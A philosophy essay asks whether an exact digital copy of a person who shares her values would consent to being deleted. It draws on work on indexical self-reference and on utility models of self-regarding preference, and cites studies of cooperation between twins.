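# Would a copy that shares your values agree to be deleted? Self-interest and the divergence of original and copy

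## The case of the consulted copy and the argument about its interests

Philosophers of personal identity have long used imaginary copying machines to ask what makes someone the same person over time. The same machines can be used to ask about consent. If a person could make an exact copy of their mind, use it as an adviser and then end its existence, would the copy agree to this? One answer is that it would, because it starts with the values of the person who made it, and that person approves of the arrangement. The objection is that people want things for themselves as well as for the world, and a copy that inherits the wish to go on living will presumably apply it to its own life.

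Alice, a hypothetical doctor in her fifties, cannot decide whether to spend the rest of her career researching a disease or near her family, and she suspects she does not know which she values more. On a Friday evening she has her mind copied. The copy runs on a computer, fast enough to do a year of thinking over the weekend. It reads, goes back over Alice's memories, tries out answers, and gives her a report on Monday morning. Alice plans to delete it after that. The pre-copy person is Alice before the copying, and she decides whether it happens. Afterwards there are two minds, the copy and the original, who goes home and carries on with Alice's life.

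Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a procedure much like Alice's for getting more work out of emulated brains, meaning software that reproduces the working of a particular brain. An employer saves an emulation at its most productive moment, starts a copy whenever a short task comes up, and deletes the copy when the task is done. Shulman expects this to raise output severalfold on jobs that take under an hour or so, but it would involve enormous numbers of short-lived minds. He thinks their willingness to go along with it depends on what they care about.

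### What the copy is

The copy in the example is what the philosopher David Chalmers calls a functional isomorph in *Mind Uploading* (2014). It has a computational element for every neuron and every other part of the brain that matters to its working, and each element gives the same outputs as the original part for the same inputs. The copy therefore goes through the same pattern of processing in a different material. Chalmers assumes that this is possible, but no program could do it if some neural process cannot be computed. Alice's procedure is also nondestructive, so the scan leaves her brain unchanged. In Chalmers's version, Dave goes through such a scan, which results in two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave.

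Deletion can only go against the copy's interests if the copy has some. Chalmers thinks that it would be conscious. He imagines replacing a brain piece by piece with working equivalents. Consciousness might vanish at a single replacement, fade away while the person behaved as usual and noticed nothing, or remain throughout. He finds the first two hard to believe, so he expects the fully replaced brain to be conscious. People who hold that consciousness is essentially biological will disagree. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, give an argument that does not depend on whether the copy is conscious. On some theories, someone's life goes well when their desires are fulfilled or their projects succeed. A system that treats certain memories and commitments as its own, and acts on them, might then have interests whether or not it feels anything. The objection needs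 only one of these two arguments to succeed.

A copy is closer to Alice than an identical twin, who shares her genes but has lived another life, because the copy remembers her childhood and her patients as its own. But even a perfect duplicate is a separate individual. Chalmers imagines a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. "If you kill the twin, I will survive," he writes, and he would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin. He allows that the twin's survival might console him a little.

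It is harder to say how the copy differs from a later self. Like the copy, Alice on Monday remembers Friday and has more or less the values she had then. Shulman calls a mind that comes from yours a "copy-descendant" and a mind that comes from the same ancestor as you a "copy-sibling". The copy and Monday's Alice are both descendants of the person who existed before the copying, but the copy is a sibling of the original. It exists alongside Alice while she decides whether it should go on existing, which an ordinary later self never does.

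Alice might try to avoid the problem by asking for a prediction of what she would conclude after a year of thought. If the prediction came from statistics about people like her, there would be nobody to delete, but a very accurate prediction may need more than statistics. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, a reference page on the danger of a computer harming minds that exist inside its own calculations, points out that the problem arises if a model is a person, even a different person from its subject. Calling the model abstract doesn't help. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the parts of a model marked "abstract" still interact causally with the rest, and that the system they make up may still be sentient. It is therefore unclear in practice where prediction ends and copying begins. Alice's example stipulates that the copy is a person.

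### What deletion is

Deleting the copy ends it permanently, leaving no stored state from which it could resume. Pausing it stops the computation but leaves everything in place. Storing it keeps a record of its state, perhaps for years, so that someone can restart it. Merging would add the copy's new memories to the original's mind, so someone would still remember the year of study.

These differences matter because much of what makes death bad may depend on its being irreversible. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg says that an emulation could have "partial deaths", in which someone restores it from a backup and it loses only the memories formed since. Alice has kept no backup. Even if she had kept one from Friday evening, the mind she started from it would remember Friday but know nothing about the year of study.

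Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) treats deleting one of several copies of an emulation as at worst something like property damage, since another copy can replace it. Deleting the last copy should count as murder, because society would lose a unique store of knowledge and experience. Both judgments are based on what everyone else loses. A copy that wanted to live would hardly be satisfied that a similar mind was available. By Monday, the two minds also no longer match exactly, because the copy has a year of thoughts that exist nowhere else, apart from what went into the report.

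Storage is not always kinder than deletion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a digital person is easy to bring back from a saved copy, and suggests that such people might need a right to leave certain conditions permanently. So a copy could prefer deletion to indefinite storage in somebody else's hands. This preference would be about its own future, and the copy might hold it even though the original had no reason to think about the matter.

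### The self-endorsement argument

Alice's approval of the plan doesn't show that the copy would approve too, even though the copy has her values, because she is approving of a plan under which she goes home and someone else stops existing. She would do better to consider the plan from the copy's side before she goes ahead.

Alice imagines waking up inside the computer with a year left, a question she badly wants to answer, and the knowledge that her family still has an Alice and that her work will continue. She sincerely concludes that she would accept this. The copy then wakes up remembering that conclusion and the reasons for it, with the same tendency to find them convincing. As Shulman says of emulations generally, copies initially share the motives, loyalties and dispositions of the saved version. If the copy refuses, something must have changed its mind, and in the first moment nothing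 has had time to. Alice would seem to know more about this copy's wishes than anyone ever knows about another person's.

This is the strongest form of the self-endorsement argument. It is based on the copy's own values, and it explains well why Alice can speak for them. It does not treat the copy as a mere tool or require Alice to be unusually selfless.

### The objection

The objection accepts that the copying worked perfectly. It runs as follows.

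1. The copy starts with all of Alice's values.
2. Some of these values are self-regarding. They are about the person who has them, as in "I want to survive".
3. A self-regarding value refers to whoever holds it.
4. The copy is a different holder from the original, from the first moment of its existence.
5. Different outcomes therefore serve the same values in the original and in the copy.
6. Continued existence is among the things that the copy's values favour for the copy.
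7. So Alice's willingness does not establish the copy's willingness, and shared values alone do not guarantee it.

The objection depends in large part on the word "I", which is an indexical, a word whose reference changes with who uses it. John Perry and David Lewis gave the best-known examples of thoughts that only a first-person expression can capture. On Saturday the original and the copy can both think "I want to survive", but if Alice carries out her plan on Monday, only the original gets what she wanted. By contrast, a cure for the disease would satisfy both, since both want one. If Alice had always wanted Alice in particular to survive, whoever was doing the wanting, then the copy would want the original to survive and might care much less about itself. The objection therefore requires that at least some of Alice's concern for herself has the first-person form.

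Shulman gives an example of how concern can fail to carry over to copies. Suppose A, who cares only about her own future selves, creates B and C and cares equally about both. B and C will not necessarily care equally about one another. Shulman thinks A would have a reason to alter them so that they do, since that would best serve her preferences. The alteration would be unnecessary if exact copying produced mutual concern by itself.

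In Alice's case, both minds exist at once, which is a reason to treat the copy as a different holder, though someone who would step into Derek Parfit's teletransporter and expect to come out at the other end may resist that claim. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that BioDave and DigiDave are identical, because they may soon be in quite different physical and mental states. The objection requires only that the original and the copy are distinct, so it doesn't have to settle which of them, if either, is the person who existed on Friday.

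Yoshizawa and Kanai offer the most direct challenge. They accept that there are two holders but deny that their interests differ. They treat each copy as a separate candidate for moral concern but individuate interests by content, so two copies with the same commitments "have the same interests". Deleting one need not frustrate those interests if the other carries on. This seems right for many of Alice's commitments. If she wants the research to get done, one surviving researcher may be enough. The argument is less convincing for the wish to survive, where "the same content" could mean the same first-person thought or the same condition for its satisfaction. The two minds share the thought, but on Monday only one of them has its wish satisfied. Yoshizawa and Kanai add that theories which base welfare on experience may count each copy separately. They also make an exception for an agent committed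 to the continuation of its own particular realization. An ordinary wish to go on living seems to fall under this exception, which would make the exception common.

Even if all its premises are granted, the objection shows only that survival is among the things the copy's values favour, and other things may outweigh it. Shulman expects "self-concerned individuals" to try to escape deletion, but he also describes groups of emulations, which he calls superorganisms, whose members accept it. Some might accept it because they do not think they lose much if a close replacement exists. Others might be like a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so many times over if other copies could take up her life's projects. Copying preserves the original's attitudes, so if Alice had been such a soldier, her copy would probably agree to be deleted. It would agree because of the content of her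 values, which someone who was not a copy could also hold.

None of this refutes the careful version of the self-endorsement argument, but it does show that the argument depends on a forecast. Alice did ask what she would want if she were the one facing deletion, but she answered on a Friday evening, having never been in that position. The match in values ensures that the copy remembers her forecast, but she could have been wrong about herself.

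### Willingness, explanation and rightness

Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether the copy would be willing to be deleted. The second is whether shared values explain its willingness. It might instead agree because it is worn out after a year alone with a hard problem, or because it thinks resistance is useless. Alice would then be right about the outcome, but for the wrong reason. The objection addresses these first two questions, which both concern the copy's psychology.

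The copy's consent may not be enough to make deleting it right. Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a lethal experiment even when a backup will replace it. Consent may not always be necessary either, if Aaronson's comparison with property damage holds. There is also a dispute about how much hypothetical consent matters. David Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, calls it puzzling because it seems to make a moral difference in many cases, yet there seem to be principled reasons why it cannot. He argues that the objections to its significance can be met. Unlike many who rely on hypothetical consent, Alice can wait until the copy exists and ask it. It is also unclear whose consent matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility of a ban on simulating living people without their consent, but Alice would satisfy such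 a rule by consenting herself, before the copy had any say.

### Two kinds of divergence

The objection is that the copy's interests diverge from Alice's as soon as it exists, because different outcomes serve each of them. In one sense their values are still the same at that moment, since the two minds have the same psychology and each would want what the other had wanted if they traded places. Their values diverge in this sense only when their psychology changes, which takes time and usually happens through different experiences. The phrase "immediate value divergence", if used at all, should refer to the divergence of interests.

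By Monday Alice's copy will probably have diverged from her in both interests and values. It will have spent a year examining what she cares about, and it may have come to care about other things. Shulman uses "value divergence" to mean this change in values after copying, and the members of his superorganisms consent to deletion after a limited time to prevent it. The time limit keeps a copy's values close to those of the saved version, but it does not prevent a divergence of interests, since a copy that wants to survive has at least as much to lose from deletion in its first hour as it would later.

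## What a self-regarding preference refers to

Steps 2 and 3 of the objection work only if Alice's wish to survive is in the first person. She might instead say that she wants Alice in particular to survive, as someone might want a particular painting to survive. The main reasons to doubt this description come from work on belief, where the examples are simpler.

### Knowing everything except which one you are

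In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went around the counter. Finally he realized that he was the shopper, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". He argues that no other way of picking himself out would explain why he stopped. If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have checked his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, believing that de Gaulle was making a mess would have had the same effect. In a variation, Perry sees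 himself in a mirror at the end of the aisle, doesn't recognize himself, and thinks "he is making a mess". That belief is true and is about Perry, but it would make him push his cart faster instead of stopping to check it.

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which he is. Since they have no facts about the world left to learn, Lewis concludes that they lack a different kind of knowledge. On his account, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and neither god can yet ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain.

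The gods might be missing a fact if there could be a second world exactly like theirs except that the two gods have changed places, because they couldn't tell which world they inhabit. Lewis replies that knowing this would not help them. A god who was certain he lived in the first world still wouldn't know which of its two mountains he lived on.

Alice's procedure could put two people in nearly this position. Suppose the copy wakes in a simulation of Alice's bedroom while Alice wakes in the real one, and each finds a complete written account of the weekend, including the deletion on Monday. (The philosopher Adam Elga has a similar puzzle about a villain, Dr. Evil, and his duplicate.) Each would know that the original goes home and the copy does not, but neither could tell from the account which one they were. Both would presumably be desperate to know, which suggests that they care about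 more than how the weekend turned out.

Lewis extends his account to desire in much the same way. Suppose each god wants exactly the world they live in and no other, but neither cares which god he is. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more than before, even though his wishes about the world were already completely specific. Lewis thinks most ordinary desires are like this. Someone who wants to be healthy wants to have a property that some inhabitants of the world have and others lack.

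He also discusses W. V. Quine's example of a cat that wants to escape a dog by getting onto a roof. In a world with two very similar cats, one may be safe on a roof while the dog has the other in its jaws. Whether this is what the cat wants or what it fears depends on which cat it is. To say what the cat wants, Quine suggested pairing each possible world with a marked point inside one of its cats. Philosophers now call such a pair a centred world. Alice's plan leads to a world of the same sort, in which two minds had each wanted to be the one that carried on.

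### Content and character

David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989) supplies terms for what stays the same and what changes when someone copies a mind. Suppose Alice and Ben both say "I am hungry", but only Alice is hungry. Their words have the same meaning in one sense, since "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Kaplan calls this kind of meaning "character". But Alice's statement is true and Ben's is false, so they have not said the same thing. Kaplan calls what someone says on a particular occasion the "content". To express the content of Alice's remark, Ben would have to tell her "You are hungry".

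Character is a function from contexts to contents. A context includes a speaker, a time and a place, and the function gives what the sentence says in that context. For the sentence "I survive", it gives:

- when the original is the speaker: that the original survives
- when the copy is the speaker: that the copy survives.

Kaplan applies the distinction to thoughts as well as words. He imagines an experiment in which twins, Castor and Pollux, grow up under identical conditions, with small corrections to their brains whenever they start to differ. Each sincerely says "My brother was born before I was". They are in the same psychological state, but only Castor's belief is true. Kaplan concludes that two people in the same cognitive state will almost inevitably disagree about something. So more accurate copying would not make the original and the copy agree about who should survive, because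 they conflict as a result of the copy inheriting the wish intact.

Kaplan's examples include hopes as well as beliefs. If yesterday was March 26, someone who has lost track of the date may still hope to finish a piece of work by March 26 without hoping to have finished it by yesterday. So whether a person wants something can depend on how they think of it. Similarly, the copy might be indifferent to "the deletion of the copy" until it realized that it was the copy.

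A comment under Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), a blog post about what makes an agent selfish, compares self-reference in a mind with a file offset, a number that specifies how far into a file a program should look. If someone moves only the offset to a computer with different files, it will point to different data, but if they move the whole computer, it will still point to the same data. The commenter argues that a mind can likewise refer to itself without containing a description of itself, because the person it values and the person doing the valuing are in the same place.

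Alice's procedure is more like duplicating the whole computer. Both machines then have the same number, and at first it leads to identical data, but each machine's number leads to the data on that machine. If someone wipes the duplicate's disk, the duplicate's number no longer leads to anything useful, even though the first machine still works.

Dai also gives a reason to think that human self-concern works by pointing. People seem to care about themselves more than about others, but nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain, so self-concern is unlikely to begin as a preference for whoever fits a description. Dai then compares possible designs for selfish agents, some of which would later acquire such a description.

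### Four wishes to survive

When Alice says she wants to live, she may be expressing several wishes, and they do not all have the same result in the copy.

| Alice's wish on Friday | What the copy wants after inheriting it | What happens to the wish if Alice deletes the copy |
|---|---|---|
| That I survive | That the copy survives | It fails |
| That Alice survives | That the original survives, if "Alice" names the original | It succeeds |
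| That someone with these memories survives | That someone with the memories in question survives | It depends which memories the copy means |
| That the work gets done | That the work gets done | It succeeds if someone else does the work |

The wish about memories also contains an indexical, "these". On Friday evening, "these memories" refers to memories the original also has. By Monday, the copy's "these memories" may include a year of reading and reflection that nobody else remembers. Alice might have thought on Friday that she would be content as long as someone remembered her life. The copy could keep this thought word for word and find that the original no longer satisfies it. To avoid this, the wish would have to specify the memories Alice had up to Friday.

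The wish about work can also include a first-person wish that is easy to miss. Some researchers want a cure to be found and would be delighted if a stranger found it, while others want to find it themselves. If Alice wants to find it herself, the copy will also want to make the discovery itself, and the possibility that the original may do so will be little consolation.

Moral philosophers make a similar distinction between reasons. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel called a reason agent-relative if stating it in general terms requires referring back to the person who has it. "Everyone has a reason to preserve their own life" refers back in this way, unlike "everyone has a reason to help cure the disease."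 Two people can accept the first principle equally and still fight over the last place in a lifeboat. The copy inherits that principle unchanged from Alice, so it has a reason to preserve itself.

This distinction does not quite match the one between first-person wishes and wishes about named people. By Parfit's test, a wish that Alice should survive is agent-neutral because everybody who has it has the same aim, even though it favours one person over all others. Nagel and Parfit were also writing about what people have reason to do, which may differ from what they want. The copy could accept an argument that its own life gives it no special reason for action and still be afraid of being deleted.

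### The case against special first-person content

Perry's and Lewis's conclusions became the standard view, but some philosophers reject it, including Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) and Ofra Magidor in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015). In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Dilip Ninan sets out their case at length before explaining why he disagrees with it.

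Cappelen and Dever rewrite the supermarket story with Superman in it. A shopper is looking for Clark Kent to tell him he is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman. When she finds out that Superman is Clark Kent, she stops looking and tells Superman to clean up. A change of belief explains her change in behaviour, as in Perry's case, but she has learned nothing about herself. This is an example of Gottlob Frege's much older puzzle about how people can think of one thing in two ways without realizing that it is one thing. For example, someone can know that Hesperus is a planet but not that Phosphorus is, though both are Venus. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Inessential Indexical*, the book concludes that Perry shows only that one cannot replace an indexical in an explanation of action with another kind of expression and be sure that the explanation stays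 true. The Superman story suggests that the same is true of names.

The sceptics treat the two gods similarly. The god on the tallest mountain knows that the god on the tallest mountain lives there, but he doesn't know that he himself does. This looks like the Hesperus case again. Ninan adds that the example may refute only the view that the objects of belief are sets of possible worlds, which Lewis once held. Those who reject that view can say that the god doesn't know the true proposition he would express with "I am on the tallest mountain". Magidor particularly criticises Lewis's claim that first-person attitudes require a move from possible worlds to centred worlds.

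Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information can resolve Frege's puzzle but not the first-person one. Someone confused about Hesperus and Phosphorus only needs to learn some astronomy, but the gods already have all the objective information, so more of it wouldn't help them. Torre and Weber also argue that first-person cases involve a way of thinking about someone that nobody else can share, which the Superman case does not.

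Ninan thinks the standard examples show less than their defenders suppose, and he relies on a different one, adapted from Perry. Two hikers meet a bear, and it chases one of them. They agree about all the facts, including which of them the bear is chasing and that it will maul him unless he curls up and plays dead. They also both want him to escape unhurt. He curls up, and his friend runs for help or shouts at the bear. If agreeing means believing and wanting the same things, and people who believe and want the same things act alike when other things are equal, then both hikers would have curled up. Ninan concludes that no single kind of content can both record what people agree about and explain what they do. He argues that only first-person attitudes cause this problem.

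Cappelen and Dever answer that other things are not equal, because the hiker can perform the action "that this hiker curls up" and his friend cannot. Ninan replies that either of them could perform the ordinary action of curling up, and the friend's failure to do so still needs explaining. Ninan's reply seems right to me only in that any adequate theory has to predict who curls up. It leaves open how much of that prediction should come from content and how much from the hikers' different positions.

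The original and the copy are in the opposite position to the hikers. They will react alike to similar news, but each wants a different person to live. They have the same wish if we compare wishes by the behaviour they predict, but not if we compare them by whether the two agree on who should live.

### What the objection needs

Andreas Stokke distinguishes Essentialism, the claim that nobody can act intentionally without first-person thoughts, from Exceptionalism, the claim that accounting for such thoughts requires departing from orthodox theories of belief and desire. Both remain in dispute. José Luis Bermúdez, for example, has defended Essentialism against Cappelen and Dever, but Daniel Morgan finds Bermúdez's argument unpersuasive, partly because it assumes that every explanation of an action involves attitudes about the agent. Morgan thinks there is a better argument that intentional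 action requires thoughts about the present time than that it requires thoughts about oneself.

The objection does not depend on either claim. Even if an agent could in principle act without first-person thoughts, Alice may still have many of them, probably including a wish to go on living. And if an orthodox theory can account for that wish, it will have to account for the copy's version too.

The sceptics could also argue that a self-regarding wish is an ordinary wish about a particular person, who happens to be the one who has it. An ordinary wish usually keeps its object when the person who has it is copied. If Alice wants to see Paris, her copy wants to see the same city. In the same way, the copy's wish to survive may be a wish for the original to survive. A theory of content may not be able to rule this out, but one can also ask whom the copy would try to protect.

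Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, says he never meant to claim that people need a mental word for "I" in order to act. He describes sitting in a bar when a waiter puts down a full mug of beer. When he sees the mug, he learns about the mug and also that he has a beer in front of him. He reaches out and drinks, and he is the one who gets the drink. Perry writes, "We all scratch our different backs in the same way." The same arrangement works for anyone with eyes, arms and a mouth, because perception normally gives people information about their own surroundings, and many actions affect the person who performs them.

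Another commenter on Dai's post similarly argues that people tend to care about their own pleasures and pains because they are "plumbed into" their own nervous systems and feel no one else's. If the copy is conscious, it will feel its own fear and not the original's. The objection can therefore use a weaker version of step 3, in which the motives that led Alice to look after herself will lead the copy to look after itself. The sceptics' arguments about content don't count against this version.

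The weaker version is a claim about psychology, so there could be exceptions, such as a mind built to protect another individual as automatically as people protect themselves. The weaker version is also harder to apply to a copy on a computer than to a hiker and a bear, because the copy has no body to pull out of the way and many of Alice's protective habits may be useless to it. But the copy still has plans for its own future and can dread not having one, which is probably enough to give it a stake in what happens on Monday.

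### Wanting Alice to live

A person could want to survive as one particular individual among others, as Alice described, but some evidence suggests that the wish doesn't usually take this form. Lewis discusses Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens has read a biography of himself without knowing that he is its subject, and he wants to find his way out. If his wish were for Rudolf Lingens to get out, he would have no reason to look for the stairs until he discovered his own name. Similarly, Quine's cat runs from a dog even though it presumably has no name for itself.

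The copy will wake up believing that it is Alice. While it believes this, it will act the same way whether it wants Alice to survive or wants its own survival. The two wishes lead to different reactions once it learns that it is the copy. If its wish is about Alice, and it accepts that Alice is the woman at home, the news should be a relief, because Alice is safe. If its wish is in the first person, the news will be frightening. Alice could test her own wish by imagining that a doctor tells her she is not Alice and that her memories belong to somebody else. She would no doubt be upset, but it is hard to believe that she would stop caring whether she lived.

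She may well have other wishes about Alice in particular. She might want her family to have Alice back on Monday, or want Alice's patients to keep the doctor they know. The copy would inherit these wishes, and the original's survival would serve them. The copy would also go on loving the same relatives and wanting them to be happy, but a wish to be there to see them happy would be a wish about itself.

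Alice might also be unusual and care about herself much as she might care about a daughter. Her copy could then want the original to live and have little interest in its own survival. But she would have to be sure that the copy took "Alice" to mean the original, because there was only one person the wish could have been about when she formed it on Friday.

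## Having the same values and wanting the same outcome

What the copy wants on Monday will depend on how much Alice values her own survival compared with a cure. Step 5 of the objection is that different outcomes serve the same values in the original and in the copy. We can state this exactly with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that someone wants more.

A function of worlds alone cannot represent the wish to survive, because the same world can satisfy that wish for the original and not for the copy. The function must also take an individual as input. Let U(w, i) be the value of world w to someone in the position of individual i. The pair (w, i) is a centred world, meaning a world with one individual marked, as a cat is in Quine's example.

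"The same values" can mean two things. Two people might have the same utility function, so that each would value any world as the other does if they traded places. Or they might rank worlds the same way, so that whenever one person prefers world A to world B, the other does too.

An exact copy has the same function as the original but may rank worlds differently, because the original ranks them by U(w, original) and the copy by U(w, copy). The rankings match only if changing the second input never changes which of two worlds ranks higher. The function resembles what Kaplan calls a character, and each ranking resembles the content that the character yields for a particular speaker.

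People can also agree about outcomes without having the same function. Suppose Alice's mother cares most about her daughter's life. She and Alice would both want Alice to survive, although only Alice would be wishing for her own survival. Her mother may therefore be happier with Monday's plan than the copy is, even though her mind is quite different from Alice's.

### Scoring the deletion

Suppose that Alice's utility function has a simple form:

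U(w, i) = a·G(w) + b·L(w, i)

G(w) is the impersonal good in the world, such as progress towards a cure, and L(w, i) is the further life that individual i gets. The weights a and b represent how much Alice cares about G and L. "I want to live" can express more than one wish, but only the wish that I survive belongs in L. A wish for Alice in particular to survive has the same value whoever holds it, so here it can go into G with the wish for a cure. If Alice also thinks it is bad for the world when anyone dies, the copy's death lowers G for both of them, and the figures for G below already include that loss.

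Let a = 1 and b = 4. Alice would then give up one unit of her own further life for anything more than 4 units of impersonal good. Deleting the copy frees computing power and money worth 10 units of G. It costs the copy 5 units of L and leaves the original's life as it was. Compared with keeping the copy, deletion scores:

- for the original: 1 × 10 + 4 × 0 = +10
- for the copy: 1 × 10 + 4 × (−5) = 10 − 20 = −10

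The original and the copy agree on how much good the freed resources will do and how much a unit of one's own life is worth. They disagree about deletion because only the copy has to subtract a loss of life from its score. The two scores happen to be the same size because of the numbers chosen, but only the sign of each score determines whether its holder favours the plan.

The copy also favours deletion once the impersonal gain exceeds 20. More generally, let g be the impersonal gain and l the further life that the copy loses. The original favours deletion if a·g is more than zero, but the copy favours it only if a·g is more than b·l. So they disagree whenever

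0 < g < (b/a)·l

which in the example means any gain between 0 and 20. If Alice cared less about her own life and b were 1, the disagreement would end at 5.

Alice can do this calculation on Friday. She has the same function as the copy will have, so she only needs to put the copy in the function's second place instead of herself. The careful version of the self-endorsement argument requires this substitution. Knowing her own values helps her predict what the copy will want, but with these numbers she should predict that it will refuse. She can still get the prediction wrong if she misjudges b.

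### Changing the example

The table shows what happens when one feature of the example changes and the rest stays the same.

| Change | Original's score for the deletion | Copy's score for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | −10 |
| The impersonal gain is 25 | +25 | +5 |
| b = 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Each gives weight 1 to the other's life | +5 | −10 |
| Each gives weight 3 to the other's life | −5 | −10 |
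| Each gives weight 4 to the other's life | −10 | −10 |
| Alice deletes the original instead, who loses 5 units of L | −10 | +10 |

If b is zero, the formula no longer depends on the individual, so anyone with the same function ranks outcomes the same way. Shared values would then be enough for the copy to agree with Alice about the deletion. Some of the self-sacrificing groups that Shulman describes may come close to this, but few people value their own lives only for the good they do.

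The copy's score stays at −10 in all three rows about concern for each other. Caring about the original doesn't make the copy more willing to die, because Alice's plan neither saves nor lengthens the original's life. Alice's concern for the copy does make a difference, because it gives her a reason to oppose the deletion. If she gave the copy's life a weight of 2, she would be indifferent, and above that she would side with the copy. If d is the weight that each gives to the other's life, they disagree when a·g is between d·l and b·l. Raising d raises the lower end of this range, so mutual concern produces agreement here by making Alice want to keep the copy.

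The result is different if the original has something to gain. Suppose she is ill, and the money from the deletion also pays for treatment that gives her 5 more units of life. With d = 3, the copy's score becomes 10 − 20 + 15 = +5, so it is willing to be deleted. The original's score is 10 + 20 − 15 = +15. With d = 1, the copy would still refuse, because its score would be 10 − 20 + 5 = −5. A copy that would die to save the original might therefore still object to dying so that she can use its computer for something else.

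The last row reverses the basic example. The original now objects and the copy approves, because the function gives no extra weight to the person who existed first. The reversal is exact only if each would lose the same amount. If the original's life with her family were worth 8 units to her, deleting her would score 10 − 32 = −22. She might reasonably think that she has more to lose than the copy, but the copy could accept this and still score its own deletion as negative.

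All these cases fit a more general condition. Suppose a plan changes the impersonal good by g, the original's further life by x and the copy's further life by y, where a loss counts as a negative number. If neither cares about the other's life, the plan scores a·g + b·x for the original and a·g + b·y for the copy. One favours it and the other opposes it when g lies between −(b/a)·x and −(b/a)·y. The width of this range is

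(b/a) × the difference between x and y

and if each gives weight d to the other's life, the b in this expression becomes b − d (as long as d is no larger than b). The range disappears if b is zero, if each cares as much about the other's life as about their own, or if the plan affects both lives equally. So the original and the copy would have no quarrel about a plan that gave each of them five more years.

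The condition also covers a copy that would be better off dead. If its future were so bad that deletion benefited it by 2 units, it would favour deletion even if that made the outcome up to 8 units worse impersonally, and the original might object.

Real preferences may not be a simple sum of G and L. Someone who would not accept death for any amount of impersonal good has no threshold like 20, and their copy presumably wouldn't have one either, so the two would disagree in more cases. The distinction between sharing a function and sharing a ranking still holds without addition, because it requires only that the value of a world can vary with one's place in it.

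### Agreeing about the world and competing for money

Katja Grace makes a similar point in a reading-group note on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She asked how the emulations Bostrom discussed, which are wholly altruistic towards other copies of the same person, would come to be that way. She thought copies would probably agree strongly about global questions, such as whether the world should be more capitalistic or whether working in technology is admirable. But she suspected that many coordination failures, perhaps most, come from selfish values. Just as two people each want the money for themselves, two copies of one person probably would too.

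Sharing general values may do little to help the original and the copy agree about money. Suppose they have to divide a fixed sum, that money counts towards L in the same way as further life, and that the division makes no difference to the impersonal good. If the original gets x more than an equal share, the copy gets x less, so the division scores (b − d)·x for the original and −(b − d)·x for the copy. Unless d equals b, one favors the division and the other opposes it, however many political and moral opinions they share.

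They might still split the money evenly, because fighting is expensive and each knows how stubborn the other is. An even split gives both of them something, but the copy has less to bargain for on Monday if the only options are deletion and survival.

### Evidence from identical twins

Grace also considered how people treat their identical twins, other relatives and future selves. She concluded that people are unusually altruistic towards those who resemble them but still very far from wholly altruistic. She did not know how much more altruistic copies would be, given their closer resemblance. Research on twins might at least show whether d tends to be larger when two people are very alike.

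*Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, in which 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged 10 to 82, played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Frozen Evolution's textbook page *Altruistic behavior lowers the biological fitness of its bearer* describes the procedure. The twins sat in different corners of a room, and in each of 100 rounds, each twin raised a blue mark to cooperate or a red one to betray. They got 3 pence each if both cooperated and 1 penny each if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that twin got 5 pence and the other got nothing.

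Identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins. According to Frozen Evolution, identical twins also became more cooperative during the game, while fraternal twins' cooperation stayed low throughout.

We can't tell from this result how much the twins cared about each other's winnings. Suppose a player values each penny her twin gets at a fraction s of a penny of her own. If she expects her twin to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3s to her and betraying is worth 5, so in a single round she will cooperate only if s is more than two thirds. If she expects a betrayal, cooperating is worth 5s and betraying is worth 1 + s, so she will cooperate only if s is more than a quarter. But over 100 rounds even two selfish players can do well by cooperating, because each can punish a betrayal in the next round, whereas a copy facing deletion has no next round in which to benefit. Identical twins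 may simply have been better at establishing cooperation, or may have expected each other to choose alike.

Similarity may also matter less than the relationship it encourages. *Neural correlates of static and dynamic social decision‐making in real‐time sibling interactions* (Hernandez‐Pena, Koch and colleagues, 2024) cites the 1999 experiment as finding that closer siblings cooperated more often and betrayed each other less often.

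*Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* measured how often pairs of children aged 7 to 13 gave the same answers to questions without consulting each other. The 53 identical pairs agreed more often than the 85 fraternal pairs or the 42 pairs of "virtual twins", who are genetically unrelated siblings of the same age. This suggests that a copy and its original would be very good at guessing each other's choices. But the children were trying to match and had no conflict of interest, so the task did not test what one would give up for the other.

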